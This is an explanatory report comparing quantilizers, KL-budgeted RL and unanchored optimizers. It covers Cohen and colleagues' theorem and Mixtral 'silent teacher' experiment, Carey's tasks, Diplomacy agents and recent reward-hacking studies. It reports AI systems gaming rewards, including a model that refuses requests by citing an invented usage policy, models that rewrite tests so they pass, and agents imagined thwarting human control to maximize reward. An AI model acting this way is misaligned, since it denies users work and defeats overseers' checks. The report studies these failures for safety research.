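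The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy fits within the budget. To conclude that the policy is harmful, we must also assume that near-maximal scores are dangerous to pursue. Cohen and colleagues argue for this with the case of an agent acting in the real world, which could get the most reward by thwarting human control and setting its own reward to the maximum. If unsafe strategies like this are the only way to a permanently near-maximal score, and the agent is clever enough to see them, a budget above $\Delta \ln 2$ allows them. Someone who thinks that ordinary good work also earns close to the maximum can accept the theorem without being worried by it.

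### Why more human data helps so slowly

The formula contains no term for the amount of human behavior the imitator has seen. More data matters only because it includes more of the simple events, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing that happened in your second month of life. They also note that developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets and still encounter road conditions that nobody has recorded.

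Their Proposition 2 shows that the complexity of the simplest event that first happens after time $t$ grows more slowly with $t$ than every computable function that tends to infinity, including $\log t$ and $\log \log t$.

The proof relies only on the time step. The event "it is now step $T$" happens once, and describing it takes about as many bits as describing the number $T$. Some enormous numbers, such as a one followed by a million zeros, have very short descriptions, so there is always a future step that is simple to describe.

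That date may be absurdly far away, so the proposition is less alarming than it sounds for a system with a limited life, but even that case isn't very comforting. Any step number up to a billion can be written in about 30 bits, plus perhaps ten to mark where the number ends. A thousand times as much experience adds only about ten bits, or seven nats (own calculations). So if the date were the only kind of event that mattered, a developer who set a safe lifetime budget and then collected a thousand times more data could raise the budget by about seven nats.

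Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the error mass $\varepsilon$ for an ideal Bayesian imitator, whereas the earlier sections assumed that better training reduces $\varepsilon$. In a new situation, the imitator assigns probability at least $2^{-\Delta}$ to a policy that maximizes the score, and more ordinary data hardly lowers that probability.

### Is KL divergence the wrong measure?

Cohen and colleagues also considered limiting total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any set of outcomes. This does much worse. They prove that a system limited in this way raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the proxy utility, even when the base distribution perfectly copies the trusted human.

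In the shop example, with a total variation limit of 0.1 around the real managers, the best-scoring system moves the full 0.1 of probability from "change nothing" to charging the stored cards. It commits the fraud 10.1% of the time, for an average hidden cost of 101. The 0.1-quantilizer commits it 1% of the time, for a cost of 10, although its total variation distance from the managers is 0.9 (own calculations). A total variation limit allows a very rare action to become much more likely, as long as the amount of probability moved is small. KL divergence penalizes such an increase more heavily, and a KL limit rules out anything the base distribution gives zero probability.

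### The Mixtral experiment

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on a language model. Their base model was the purely predictive version of Mixtral 8x7B. In a written conversation between a teacher and a student, Mixtral wrote the student's lines and an RL agent wrote the teacher's. A small sentiment classifier rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

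Mixtral was also the agent's base distribution. The agent was a single trained layer that read Mixtral's internal activations and adjusted its probabilities for the next token. Another output set how much of the remaining KL budget to use on that token. The budget then fell by the log ratio of the agent's probability to Mixtral's for the token produced. Cohen and colleagues had first tried the usual fixed penalty per nat, but they could not find a good coefficient. Once the agent discovered a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a coefficient high enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They consider their hard budget more robust than industry practice.

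Cohen and colleagues ran seven training runs, three with a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others. The results therefore describe agents that learned to earn high reward, and are weaker evidence about how often training succeeds at 10 nats.

The agents learned to say nothing, whereas a kind teacher would presumably have made the student happy. When the teacher's line is empty, Mixtral tends to continue with an empty student line, which the classifier rates as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Silence also takes very few tokens, so more replies fit into the conversation. Suppose an ordinary exchange takes 64 tokens and always delights the student, for a reward of 1, while a silent exchange takes 8 tokens. The 256-token conversation then holds four delighted replies,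 for a total reward of 4, or 32 silent ones, for a total of 16 (illustrative figures, own calculation).

With 20 nats, the agents used most of the budget needed for silence at the start, because the first few empty lines were unlikely under Mixtral. Once the pattern was established, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. These agents also switched from double to single spacing between lines, which fitted in even more replies and again used budget roughly once. With 10 nats, the budget was too small to change the spacing or guarantee that every line was empty. The agents still used nearly all of it to move toward silence, with moderate success.

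The pattern resembles the proof, in which most of the divergence comes from a single switch to a simple policy that the imitator can then predict. When Cohen and colleagues trained agents further on 512-token conversations with the same total budget, the divergence per token was lower, but the share of empty lines stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. This matters for how developers set limits, and the researchers recommend thinking about total divergence because a small figure per token can hide a permanent change in behaviour.

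They then had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, compare pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the agent that had been optimized less.

| Pair | How often the first was judged better | How often the first was judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | 84.7% (±4.1) | 71.0% (±5.1) |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | 88.7% (±3.6) | 96.0% (±2.2) |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 82.3% (±4.3) | 85.7% (±4.0) |

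The margins are 95% confidence intervals, and their width implies about 300 comparisons per figure (own calculation). A language model is an imperfect judge of teaching, but most people would probably agree that a teacher who never answers is worse than one who does.

### How much the experiment confirms

The argument behind Theorem 1 applies in practice only if an imitator gives some probability to actions the humans would never take, an optimizer can exploit this, high-scoring policies are simple, and the imitator is especially unlikely to rule out simple behavior. Cohen and colleagues say that their experiment supports all of these conditions except the simplicity of high-scoring policies. Silence was simple and probably close to the best strategy available, but that was a coincidence of this particular reward. In the theorem, the high-scoring policy is simple because "search for whatever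 scores well" is a short program, and the agents in the experiment weren't capable of such a search.

The conversation also had no unprecedented event that set off the change. The change began with the first few lines, so the experiment doesn't test the idea of waiting for such an event.

The claim that the agent's silence is inhuman rests on a guess about the training data. Ten nats is a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations collected for training would have a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student who says things like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent is within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the process that generated the data. They didn't measure how often such transcripts occur, and nobody outside Mistral AI could easily do so. Text from the web may well contain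 transcripts with missing lines, which would look like a silent teacher.

The inference also holds only if the agent is silent in nearly every conversation. An agent that was silent in only half of them could stay within 10 nats of the data even if just one in two billion recorded conversations showed the same silence (own calculation). So the guess is safer for the 20-nat agents, which are habitually silent, than for the 10-nat agents, which are only partly silent, although 20 nats allows a much larger departure from the data.

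### What this means for quantilizers

Cohen and colleagues mention quantilization only as a closely related approach. The comparison that follows is this report's own reasoning.

A single selection uses at most $\ln(1/q)$ nats, so a KL budget of $b$ nats corresponds to a quantile of $q = e^{-b}$. The last two columns of the table give the number of successive selections needed for the sum of these upper limits to reach the budget.

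| Divergence from the imitator | Equivalent single selection | Selections at q = 0.1 | Selections at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 nats | q = 0.01 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 nats (smaller Mixtral budget) | q ≈ 1/22,000 | 5 | 3 |
| 20 nats (larger Mixtral budget) | q ≈ 1/485,000,000 | 9 | 5 |
| 693 nats (1,000 bits) | q ≈ 10⁻³⁰¹ | 302 | 151 |

One selection at $q = 0.01$ uses 4.6 nats of divergence, less than half that of the weaker agents in the experiment, which only partly managed to fall silent. Cohen and colleagues did not test a budget that small. Nine successive selections at $q = 0.1$ allow 20.7 nats, slightly more than the budget at which the agents reliably went silent. A chatbot that quantilizes each of its replies at $q = 0.01$ reaches that budget by the fifth reply. The robot arm that picks the best of 75 movements up to 40 times can use as much as 133 nats in one attempt, according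 to the upper limit that Beirami and colleagues proved.

Divergences this large are hard to reach by sampling and selecting once. Best-of-$n$ would need about 60,000 candidates before its divergence could reach 10 nats, and a quantilizer at one in 485 million would need at least hundreds of millions of samples for each output. RL avoids this sampling because it changes the probabilities directly. In practice, divergences of this size come from repeated selection or from training against the score.

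A failure under a 10-nat KL budget doesn't prove that a quantilizer with the matching $q$ of one in 22,000 would fail equally badly, because a KL budget limits only an average. Behavior that appears in one in two billion of the imitator's conversations can appear in half of the budgeted system's conversations, but in at most about one in 88,000 of the quantilizer's.

Theorem 1 still carries over to quantilizers, because its proof limits the probability ratio for every sequence of actions as well as the average. The high-scoring policy makes no sequence more than $2^{\Delta}$ times as likely as the imitator does. By the argument behind Taylor's optimality theorem, a quantilizer has the highest average score of any strategy whose ratios stay within $1/q$. So if a quantilizer with $q \le 2^{-\Delta}$ selects once among complete plans for the rest of its life, including what to do after each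 possible observation, it must score at least as well on average as the high-scoring policy in the theorem. If high scores are dangerous, this quantilizer is dangerous even if the humans it imitates behave well.

At $q = 0.01$, this requires $\Delta$ to be at most 6.6 bits, which is less than one character of code. No program for a search over policies is that short. If the imitator gave the high-scoring policy only the minimum weight, a 0.01-quantilizer would follow it about once in 10,000 decisions with $\Delta$ at 20 bits, and with negligible probability at 1,000 bits. So the theorem gives no reason to expect ordinary optimization from a single mild selection.

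Repeated selection is different, because a system that quantilizes every message at $q = 0.01$ has a total allowance of more than 1,000 bits after 151 messages. Unlike an RL system with a lifetime budget, it can't save up this allowance, because each message can use at most 4.6 nats (about 6.6 bits). A switch that is extremely unlikely all at once therefore remains nearly impossible, but one made up of many moderately unusual steps becomes possible, as with the pyramid scheme.

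A mild quantilizer can still amplify ordinary training errors in its imitator. The imitator sends the fake invoices with probability 0.004, so a system that always sent them would diverge from it by only 5.5 nats. A 0.01-quantilizer, which diverges by 4.6 nats, sends them 40% of the time. Amplifying such an error takes far fewer nats than anything in Theorem 1, and it requires no search or unprecedented event.

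### The imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using the pessimistic imitator, which takes the lowest of its plausible models' probabilities, as the base. In the shop, the honest program gives fraud no probability after the first overseas order, so the pessimistic imitator gives it none either, whatever the twin predicts. Any system within $b$ nats of this imitator is then also within $b$ nats of the real humans, as long as the true model of the humans is among the plausible ones. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, tested the imitator in an invented travel agency, where it chose restaurants for three fussy clients. It had about half a million candidate models of the agent it was copying. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. But the researchers had included the true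 model among the candidates, which they acknowledge is unrealistic in many settings. Designers must also set the threshold for "plausible" well below the starting weight of the true model, which they don't know. The proven limit on requests for help is very loose. For the travel agency, it allows the cubes of the probabilities of asking to add up to about $2 \times 10^{50}$ (own calculation, assuming equal starting weights). There is also no efficient way to approximate the imitator, and someone has to be available to answer when it asks for help.

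### Later evidence and criticism

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the Mixtral experiment or a direct test of the theorem's argument on a model from 2025 or 2026, though there is some evidence on related questions.

Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models are RL agents kept close to a purely predictive base model by a KL penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes such a penalty as typical when developers train on human preferences, though they have often already fine-tuned the reference model on demonstrations. However, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on scores given by other models and left the penalty out by default because they had not seen it improve performance.

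One of their results looks a lot like the silent teacher, in that a short recipe earns high scores regardless of the request. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained against a judge that reasons before it scores, learned to refuse the user's request by citing a usage policy it had invented, then add an assessment saying that the refusal was appropriate. When GPT-4.1 judged creative writing, these outputs beat those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Because the run had no KL penalty, we can't tell from it how many nats the recipe would require.

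A KL penalty can also preserve the base model's bad habits, because it penalizes a system for dropping anything the base model does, harmful or not. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) contains a small experiment on this, and explains that once the training goal includes the penalty, making bad outputs rarer must lower the average return.

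*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives more encouraging evidence. It used a KL penalty to keep a reference persona (a characteristic way that the model behaves) unchanged during RL. Reward hacking fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and the models kept their accuracy gains. A well-chosen reference can therefore suppress a known exploit. However, the reference here is the model's own earlier behavior, and the test doesn't cover whether an optimizer could find some other simple exploit that incurs little KL penalty.

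When Cohen and colleagues posted the work on LessWrong, one commenter raised the more basic objection that the plan would work only until someone wanted an AI to do what people can't do themselves. Another replied that if designers can extend past rewards to a new situation, they can probably extend normal behavior to it too. The first disagreed and said that rewards can be extended further, because a person can reasonably reward a system for winning at chess or curing malaria even if it takes some steps the person wouldn't have taken.

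A different commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images changed very slightly to fool a classifier. The commenter suggested checking that outputs look normal at several scales, from single tokens up to a summary of the whole text, but noted that the idea is untested. The check might well catch the silent teacher, because each later token is unsurprising but any summary of the conversation would be strange. It would do less against a fraud that reads like a sound business plan.

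Cohen and colleagues accept much of the objection about superhuman tasks. They write that any penalty that prevents radically inhuman behavior could also limit what a superhuman system can achieve, and they aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

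## The imitator alone, the quantilizer and the unanchored optimizer compared

How much risk a designer should accept for better-than-human results depends on what else the designer could build. A quantilizer over a flawed imitator compares poorly with one over real people, but nobody has access to real people's exact probabilities. On one view, the realistic alternative is an unanchored optimizer, meaning one without a model of human behavior that limits how far it may depart from that behavior. The imitator alone is also an alternative, because a designer who has trained one can use it without selection.

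### The same error in three systems

The comparison uses the shop's flawed imitator, which sends invoices for goods nobody ordered with probability 0.004. An unanchored optimizer can also consider actions that the imitator would almost never propose, so the list includes one more hypothetical action, writing false sales into the payment provider's records. It has a proxy utility of 500 and a hidden cost of 100,000. No manager would do this, and the imitator does it once in a billion tries. The figures are illustrative, and the calculations in the table are this report's own.

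| System | Sends fake invoices | Falsifies records | Average proxy utility | Average hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator alone | 0.4% | 1 in a billion | 19.9 | 5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 4% | 1 in 100 million | 49.4 | 50 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 40% | 1 in 10 million | 76 | 500 |
| Unanchored optimizer | Never | Always | 500 | 100,000 |

The imitator makes its mistake at the rate $\varepsilon$ that remains after training, and a quantilizer can raise that rate to $\varepsilon/q$, as derived earlier. The optimizer never sends the invoices, because false records score higher. It doesn't use the imitator, so it can't pick up the imitator's errors, but it is also no less likely to choose an action because people rarely take it.

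Nearly all of the quantilizer's advantage over the optimizer comes from the false records. Without that entry, the optimizer charges stored cards every time, at a hidden cost of 1,000, only twice the 0.01-quantilizer's, whereas with it the optimizer does 200 times as much harm as the quantilizer. The comparison with an unanchored optimizer is therefore a strong argument for quantilizing if only a wide search would find the score's worst exploits, and a weak one if people already use those exploits now and then.

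A worst-case analysis that puts no limit on harm can't rank these systems. Carey proves that if a strategy ever takes an action with a base probability of zero, some pattern of hidden harm fits the human record perfectly and still makes the strategy's performance arbitrarily bad. With the managers as the base distribution, this applies to the optimizer, both quantilizers and the imitator, since all of them sometimes take actions that no manager would take.

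The ranking comes back once a single action can do at most $c_{\max}$ of harm. If $h$ is the managers' average hidden cost, the upper limits on expected cost are

$$h + \varepsilon\,c_{\max}, \qquad \frac{h + \varepsilon\,c_{\max}}{q}, \qquad c_{\max}$$

for the imitator, the quantilizer and the optimizer. In the shop they come to 401, 40,100 and 100,000 at $q = 0.01$. The quantilizer has a better guarantee than the optimizer only if $\varepsilon + h/c_{\max} < q$, so if the error mass reaches $q$, a designer gains no guarantee by anchoring to the imitator (own calculations).

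### Danger in step with power

Adam Jermyn argued against quantilizing a learned model in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022). With $q$ close to 1, the system takes one sample and is no more capable than a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare under the base distribution.

Prompting for an extremely capable person gets the best human performance, along with the risks such people bring. A brilliant biologist might invent something very beneficial that also makes engineered pandemics more likely. Jermyn regards this as the general problem of making people more capable, which isn't specific to AI.

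Lowering $q$ weakens the formal guarantee and leads to the superhuman biologists and deceptive AIs described earlier. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying model to the same extent that it is more powerful.

Taylor's paper describes a variant called targeted impact that is meant to avoid this trade-off. Jermyn admitted to not following the argument for it and left open whether it works.

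A commenter under the post accepted this point but denied that it counted against quantilizers, since they are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from a generative model, not to "make generative models safer." The commenter added that the training distribution must in fact be safe and the task must not need very hard filtering.

Jermyn and the commenter are answering different questions. Jermyn considers whether someone who already has a generative model should add selection. The commenter considers whether someone who wants a system that pursues a score should tie it to a generative model.

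The shop's figures support both of them. The score minus the hidden cost is 14.9 for the imitator, −0.6 for the 0.1-quantilizer and −99,500 for the unanchored optimizer. Adding selection to this imitator loses 15.5 points, while anchoring the optimizer to the imitator at the same $q$ avoids nearly all of the optimizer's loss. Selection at $q = 0.1$ would have done better than the imitator alone if the imitator had sent fake invoices less than 0.22% of the time (own calculations).

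These systems also achieve very different scores, so a fairer comparison holds the score constant. A designer could match the 0.01-quantilizer's average score of 76 without an anchor by running the optimizer 11.7% of the time and the imitator otherwise. The average cost would be about 11,700, compared with 500 for the quantilizer. If nobody can falsify the records, the mixture must run the optimizer 70% of the time to reach the same score, and its average cost is 702 (own calculations). The quantilizer is then only modestly better than the mixture.

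For a learned model, the commenter's first condition should be tightened to require that the model's own output is safe, including the outputs that the score selects. The managers in the shop provide a fairly safe training distribution, and the trouble comes from what the imitator added to it.

Another commenter under the post pointed out that the guarantee relies on a limit to the hidden cost of each action, and Jermyn doubted that any useful limit exists. A quantilizer over real people doesn't need one, because Taylor's bound depends only on the average hidden cost of human behavior. But the commenter is right about a quantilizer over an imitator, since $c_{\max}$ multiplies the error mass in the bound above. If a single action can do unlimited harm, there is no guarantee even when $\varepsilon$ is tiny.

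### Carey's three tasks

Carey ran the only experiment that compares imitation, quantilization and plain optimization on the same tasks. He altered three standard test environments so that the score given to the system differed from the performance he wanted.

| Task | Recorded human runs | Score given to the system | Performance wanted | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | Reach the finish in few steps | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish |
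| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Length of the run plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | The game's own score | That score, less a penalty for keeping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

The quantilizers learned only from the human runs that ranked highest on the given score, while the imitator learned from all of them. The optimizers were reinforcement-learning agents, with a different algorithm for each task. The Mountain Car algorithm was chosen because it does well when it receives the true reward, so its failure came from the score and not from an inability to drive the car.

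Every optimizer scored high but performed badly by the standard Carey cared about. The quantilizers outperformed the optimizers in all three tasks, although no theorem guaranteed this.

The quantilizers did much less well against the imitator. Only the Hopper quantilizer at $q = 0.01$ was substantially better than imitation. The Hopper quantilizers with larger values of $q$ were about as good as the imitator, and those in Mountain Car and Video Pinball were somewhat worse.

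In theory, quantilization should have done best in Video Pinball, the only task that met the condition for a guarantee, because the penalty for the bumper trick can only lower the true score. But the quantilizers' game scores in that task showed no clear trend as $q$ fell, whereas in the other two tasks a smaller $q$ did raise the given score. One possible reason is that too few runs remained to learn from, only about four at $q = 0.01$.

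Hopper favors an anchor because its score, forward lean, tracks performance only within the range of human behavior. Carey chose lean because it correlates with performance in the human runs. The people who leaned most were also good at hopping, so copying them helped. The optimizer pushed lean far beyond anything a person had done, where the correlation no longer holds. Quantilizers are meant for scores that fail in this way.

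Carey's results call for some caution, partly because he trained only five networks per setting. His description of the methods gives a range of $q$ from 0.125 to 0.5, but his chart of results shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, so the most important result, the one clear win over imitation, lies outside the stated range. He also reports a total of 3,835 Hopper runs, but his own 1,462 and a student volunteer's 2,273 add up to 3,735, which is a harmless slip.

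The larger limitation is that Carey selected before he trained the networks, so none of his quantilizers could raise an imitator's error from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/q$. The experiment supports the claim that staying near human behavior protects against a bad score, but it doesn't test what happens when the system selects from a model of human behavior.

Carey's theorems also describe a case where the unanchored optimizer can be the better choice. Suppose the score never overstates an action's value by more than $c$, but may understate it by any amount. The best guarantee then comes from either the optimizer, which guarantees its top score minus $c$, or exact imitation, and never from a quantilizer in between. In the original shop, where the top score is 100 and the worst harm is 1,000, the optimizer guarantees −900 and exact imitation of the managers guarantees 18.5. If no action could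 do more than 50 of harm, the optimizer would guarantee 50, more than exact imitation (own calculations), so anchors are better suited to settings where a single action can do a lot of damage.

### Anchored search in Diplomacy

Work in 2021 and 2022 compared anchored and unanchored systems on a much harder problem, the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, all moving at once, and nobody can win without some cooperation. The systems played the version without conversation, in which players signal their intentions only through moves.

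Jacob, Wu and colleagues trained an imitator on human games in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021). They then had a search program choose moves to maximize its expected result minus $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,M)$, where $S$ is the program's distribution over moves and $M$ is the imitator's. A large $\lambda$ makes the program copy the imitator, and $\lambda = 0$ removes the penalty.

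With $\lambda = 0.1$, the program predicted human moves about as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of the imitator. With a milder anchor, $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored about 5% higher than search without the penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better.

The same held in chess and Go, where the usual search method works like a penalty for leaving a reference policy. Jacob and colleagues found that adding search to an imitator of chess players rated around 1900 raised the share of their moves it predicted from 53.2% to 54.3%. In Go the share rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. The programs with search also won more than 85% of their games against the imitator alone.

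In a mixed pool of eight Diplomacy programs, the imitator averaged 7.9% of the points, search without the penalty 31.3% and anchored search 32.9%. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3%. The two search averages each have a standard error of 0.7 points, so the gap between them is only about 1.6 standard errors (own calculation).

Search without the penalty was still partly anchored, though, because on each turn it considered at most 30 moves per player, all sampled from the imitator. That makes it closer to best-of-30 than to the optimizer that falsifies payment records, and it did nearly as well as the version with the penalty. Programs that had learned by playing against themselves played much less like humans, and two of them predicted only 29.1% and 37.8% of human orders.

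Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept the anchor throughout self-play training. They named the resulting agents Diplodocus and tested them against a population of other programs, then in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each tournament game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program.

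| Agent | Use of human data | Average score against programs | Rank among 43 players in the tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor throughout training | 29% | 3 |
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor throughout training | 28% | 1 |
| DNVI-NPU | Self-play kept using the human model to suggest moves | 20% | – |
| BRBot | Learned to beat the imitator | 18% | 6 |
| DNVI | Started from the imitator, then unanchored self-play | 15% | – |
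| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

Although DNVI began with a human-like policy, it drifted away from human play during training and ended only slightly ahead of DORA, which never saw a human game. Diplodocus-High improved its score while still predicting human moves well. Three expert players who judged the games without knowing which agent was which all picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

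Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the tournament's error margins are wide. Diplodocus-High averaged 27% and BRBot 23%, each with a margin of 4 points, so the tournament alone doesn't clearly show which is stronger or prove that Diplodocus beats the best people.

BRBot trained against six copies of an imitator with no restraint on its own play, so it could learn to exploit blunders that the imitator makes and people don't. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute part of Diplodocus's success to avoiding this problem. They modeled the other players as people who mostly avoid very bad moves, which gave the agent fewer false weaknesses to learn from. BRBot's imitator modeled the opponents rather than serving as the base distribution, but the failure is related because optimization exploited errors in a model of people.

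These results are limited evidence about safety. The score in Diplomacy measures the actual goal, winning, so an agent can't exploit a gap between the two. Human-like play also helps in Diplomacy because the other players are human, but acting like a human needn't help in running a shop. And the Diplodocus agents were only loosely anchored. After the first turn they chose their own moves with $\lambda = 0.0001$, while they modeled the other players with values of up to 0.1. The work shows that an anchor can make a system more capable than unanchored training does, but it doesn't measure harm.

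### Language models with and without a penalty

According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), several recent projects with rule-based rewards leave out the KL penalty that anchors a language model to the one it started from, because the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. Ackermann and colleagues add that leaving it out is risky when the reward comes from a learned model or a language model acting as judge.

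Liu and colleagues tested that situation. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a 14-billion-parameter judge that doesn't reason before scoring, and used a much stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of true quality. They repeated the training with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. At every weight the model showed similar reward hacking, in that its scores from the training judge rose without a matching rise in scores from the stronger judge. Liu and colleagues note that Gao, Schulman and Hilton also found no measurable benefit from the penalty in 2023.

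That result doesn't rule out that a heavier penalty would stop the hacking, though presumably by stopping most of the learning. It fits the silent-teacher experiment, where a simple exploit required so few nats of divergence that a penalty light enough to allow learning couldn't prevent it.

Ackermann and colleagues propose a method without an anchor. They argue that reward hacking often occurs at narrow peaks of the score, where a small change in the answer changes the reward a lot. For example, a judge may give a wrong answer high marks because of its formatting. They therefore penalize the size of the training gradient, which steers the model toward flatter regions where the score tends to be more accurate. In one run, a small Qwen model was trained on school mathematics with a slightly larger Qwen model as the judge. The gradient grew just as the small model began to exploit the judge's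 errors and its true performance collapsed. Adding the penalty prevented this.

Across their experiments, the method did better than a KL penalty. Their theory assumes continuous actions, which text doesn't have, and they acknowledge that it doesn't cover a score that is wrong over a broad, flat region. Still, the finding complicates the reply to Jermyn, because "unanchored" covers a range of systems, and a developer who gives up the anchor may have better options than plain optimization.

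Best-of-$n$ shows the same problem without any training. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports an earlier result by Dubois and colleagues, who trained a reward model on preferences of which 25% were wrong, about the rate at which human annotators disagree. Quality fell once $n$ passed 16. At $n = 16$ the output can be at most 1.84 nats from the base model, by the formula of Beirami and colleagues (own calculation), so a noisy score can spoil even fairly mild selection.

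Some remedies change the selection step. One subtracts a penalty for distance from the base model from each candidate's score before selecting the highest-scoring one. Another scores each candidate with several reward models, which reduces reward hacking without eliminating it, according to work reviewed in *From Curiosity to Caution*.

### Whose mistake did selection find?

All of these studies show systems exploiting a score, which is not in itself evidence that systems exploit imitators. A system exploits the score when it chooses something bad that scores well, even if people do it too. It exploits the imitator when the bad choice is available, or common, only because the imitator misrepresents people.

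In the shop, the 0.01-quantilizer's average hidden cost is 500. Of this, 100 comes from charging stored cards, which exploits the score, and 400 comes from fake invoices, which the imitator introduced. Researchers could measure the two parts in a real system by applying the same score and the same $q$ to recorded human actions and to the imitator's samples, then comparing the harm. Carey quantilized recorded human actions, while the language-model studies select or train on a model's own outputs. None did both, and none measured how often trusted people would produce the outputs that the systems learned to prefer.

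*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) comes closest to this comparison, using a model small enough that everything can be computed exactly. A transformer learned to multiply two single digits, with 64 possible questions and 100 possible answers. An automatic checker was designed to accept the right answer and one wrong answer per question. Before reinforcement learning, the model had seen a few examples of the accepted wrong answers, so it gave them some probability.

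Li and colleagues first consider the ideal outcome of training with a KL penalty, in which probability shifts toward accepted answers but the ratio between any two answers that earn the same reward doesn't change. The share of wrong answers among the accepted ones stays the same, so they describe the model's errors as inherited from the base model.

This restates the $\varepsilon/q$ rule. Suppose the base model gives the right answer 20% of the time, an accepted wrong answer 2% and rejected answers 78%. With a very weak penalty, the ideal outcome keeps only accepted answers, so the right answer rises to 90.9% and the wrong one to 9.1%. Their ratio is still ten to one, but the wrong answer is 4.5 times as common as before. A quantilizer with $q = 0.22$, the share of answers that the checker accepts, would do the same (own calculation). Researchers may call this inheritance if they count the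 error rate among accepted answers, or amplification if they count it among all answers.

Real training departed from the ideal in both directions. The same weights handle every question, so when the checker for one question rejects a wrong answer, that answer becomes less likely on other questions too, and when the checker accepts it, it becomes more likely. When only one question accepted a given wrong answer, the share of wrong answers among accepted ones fell from 12.8% to 2.5%. When every question accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16%, though it varied widely between runs. Under a training method closer to common practice, it rose by 66 percentage points. The effect disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the network.

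Anchoring to the base model did not always help. Where training suppressed the wrong answers, a strong KL penalty removed the benefit, lowering accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty kept the model close to the base model's mixture of right and wrong answers, which was worse than what training could reach. A literal quantilizer has the same weakness, because it never learns that an action was a mistake elsewhere.

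The experiment also bears on which flaws a designer should fix first. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to the checker that removed the same number of errors. At the higher of two learning rates, the model ended up 38 points more accurate when they removed errors involving a wrong answer it tended to repeat across questions than when they removed scattered errors. They present the link to large models as a hypothesis, because they planted the errors themselves and a two-digit answer is much simpler than a business plan.

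*Countdown-Code* (2026) provides evidence from larger models that what a model learns before reinforcement learning affects how it cheats later. The models had to solve number puzzles in code and could tamper with the files. A 7-billion-parameter model that had first learned from examples cheated in 85% of its attempts, almost always by rewriting the test so that it passed everything. A 3-billion-parameter model that had seen no such examples cheated in about 60% and changed the puzzle's target number instead. The difference in size may also have affected these results. But they suggest that a base model can supply the exploit that optimization then settles on, much as the shop's imitator supplies the invoices.

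### Safer than what?

A system can be safer than a dangerous alternative and still be unsafe. In the shop, the 0.01-quantilizer does 1/200 of the harm that the unanchored optimizer does, but it still defrauds customers half the time. Someone who hears only that quantilizers are safer than optimizers might deploy one where they would otherwise have deployed nothing, so even an accurate comparison could lead to more harm.

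A comparison can still settle a choice among the available systems. If a company has already decided to automate sales and only has to choose how, the optimizer's −99,500 is a good reason to insist on an anchor. The same applies if a competitor is about to release the optimizer and a quantilizer would take its place.

The best quantile depends on the imitator's error mass as well as on the managers. With a perfect imitator, the best quantile for the shop is 0.1, with a net result of 37.4. With the flawed one, it is about 0.5, and the net result is only 19.5. A designer who set $q = 0.1$ for the flawed imitator because of the managers' good record would get −0.6, worse than with the imitator alone (own calculations).

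The comparison should also include not automating. The managers net 18.5, only one point less than the best quantilizer over the flawed imitator. For an owner who can keep them, the harm an unanchored optimizer would do is no reason to use a quantilizer, since keeping the managers avoids that harm too.
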